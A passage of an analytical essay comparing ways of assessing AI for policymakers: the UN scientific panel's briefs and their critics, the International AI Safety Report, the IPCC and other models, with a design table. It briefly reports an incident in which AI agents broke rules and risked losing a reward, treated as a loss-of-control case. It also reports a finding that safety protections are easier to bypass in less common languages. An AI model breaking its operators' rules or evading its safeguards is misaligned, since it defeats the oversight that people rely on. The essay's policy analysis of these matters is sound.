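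The second brief covers how countries can build their ability to use AI. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a page from the UN's innovation network, dates it 20 November, three days before a summit on AI safety in Barbados. The panel mainly concluded that countries can benefit without building the most advanced models, by using existing systems or adapting openly available ones (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). It also found that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some less widely used languages. These findings are useful, but most of them could probably have waited until May.

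The panel issues a new document every two or three months, but the two briefs cover different subjects, so it has not updated most of its July report. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and the founding resolution left the working procedures vague.

Because the panel can choose any subject, its choices attract criticism. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask why the panel began with this incident and why it treated it mainly as a fault in the AI agents. They see an ordinary corporate failure of security and oversight, for which liability law already provides a remedy. They also object to wording that gives the agents human motives, such as the description of agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward.

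The complaint about wording is fair, since a disclaimer at the start of a document does little for someone who reads only one paragraph. The complaint about blame is weaker. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the press release for the brief, gives the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. A company can be at fault for poor security while its training methods also produce agents that break rules, and officials need to know about both.

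### Other regular assessments of AI

Several other publications track AI on their own schedules, though none serves quite the same purpose. The UK AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It mostly presents the institute's own tests of leading models, so it supplies evidence for a synthesis such as the International AI Safety Report. The institute can test some models before release, which shortens the wait for a study of them, but outsiders can't repeat many of the tests.

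The *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich and his colleagues, has come out every year since 2018. It covers research, business and politics, and governments do not formally review it. Its most useful feature is that it ends with predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's.

Stanford University's AI100 project plans to publish a study every five years for a century. The first two appeared in 2016 and 2021, the second 14 months before ChatGPT was released. Such a series can show how expectations change over decades, but an official reading the 2021 study in 2024 would have found little about the systems people were using.

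Online databases have almost no delay. Epoch AI keeps one on AI models, METR posts new time horizons on its website, and volunteers and editors add cases to the AI Incident Database as they come in. But a minister can't tell from a database entry whether a result is surprising or how far to trust it. Databases are probably most useful when a report links to them beside each figure that will go out of date.

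### Agreement and authority

An official who reads that "experts agree" needs to know which experts, and how their agreement was established. Bommasani distinguishes evidence synthesis from producing evidence and forming a consensus, which people often confuse with it. He defines consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. A synthesis can report an existing consensus but doesn't create one.

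He calls the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available for AI policy and thinks it should remain a synthesis. It already takes over a hundred people many months to produce, and building consensus as well would slow it down. He would leave consensus-building to NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He also warns that rival efforts to form a consensus could fragment it, whereas duplicate syntheses do little harm.

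AI companies fund much of NeurIPS and employ many of the people who attend, but Bommasani thinks the organisers could manage this with rules on conflicts of interest. His distinction between synthesising evidence and getting a field to agree is more convincing than his choice of NeurIPS as host. It also supports interim updates, because a small team can revise a synthesis in weeks, but asking a whole field to agree again every four months is impractical.

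Some people object to any "IPCC for AI" because they think it would give weak evidence too much authority. The IPCC assesses a field with decades of measurements and well-tested physics, whereas much of the evidence on AI risk comes from preprints and company documents, often about models that developers have already replaced. A UN-backed panel could make a provisional judgement look like settled science, and governments might then write it into law.

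The preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who design and train them. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that this apparently neutral definition, which 40 experts accepted, is political because it hides who is responsible. He also quotes a bullet point on page 38 of the report that blames harm primarily on design and deployment decisions, so the panel hadn't overlooked the point. But other bodies are much more likely to copy the definition than that bullet point.

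A panel risks false authority mostly through how it words its findings. The IPCC's vocabulary for uncertainty and the "Differing views" section of Bengio's 2024 interim report are both meant to prevent this. The UN panel has taken some of the same care by saying that it has no reliable estimate of how likely the worst outcomes are. Speed is a more serious worry. The IPCC earned its reputation through slow, open review, and a panel that writes in four months can't gain the same reputation just by having a similar name.

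### The designs side by side

The two proposals in the table never came into use, so their entries describe plans. The costs are rough estimates because few of these bodies publish a budget for a single report.

| Design | Interval | Review | Final say on the text | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC full assessment | 5 to 7 years | Several rounds by experts and governments | 195 governments, for the summary | Hundreds of authors, for years |
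| Yearly climate indicators | 1 year | Journal peer review | The scientists | Over 70 scientists |
| Living medical review | Search often monthly, revise when needed | Full at first, then new studies only | The review team | A small team with no fixed end date |
| Slow UN report, proposed by Pouget and colleagues | Several years | Scientists and governments together | Governments | Probably similar to the IPCC |
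| Working groups, proposed by Morse and colleagues | 6 months | Expert committee, after a public draft | Experts, but 40 states for the yearly report | Roughly 75 to 100 experts |
| UN panel's annual report | About 1 year | Mainly the panel itself | The 40 members | 40 members and a secretariat |
| UN thematic brief | When needed, two in 2026 | Lighter than for the annual report | The panel | The same 40 members |
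| International AI Safety Report | About 1 year | Government nominees, specialists, companies, civil society | The Chair | 33 writers and a secretariat |
| Key Update | Two in 2025, none in 2026 | Government nominees, advisers, a few specialists | The Chair | 13 to 18 writers |
| Online database | Continuous | Editors check entries | The host organisation | Permanent staff or volunteers |
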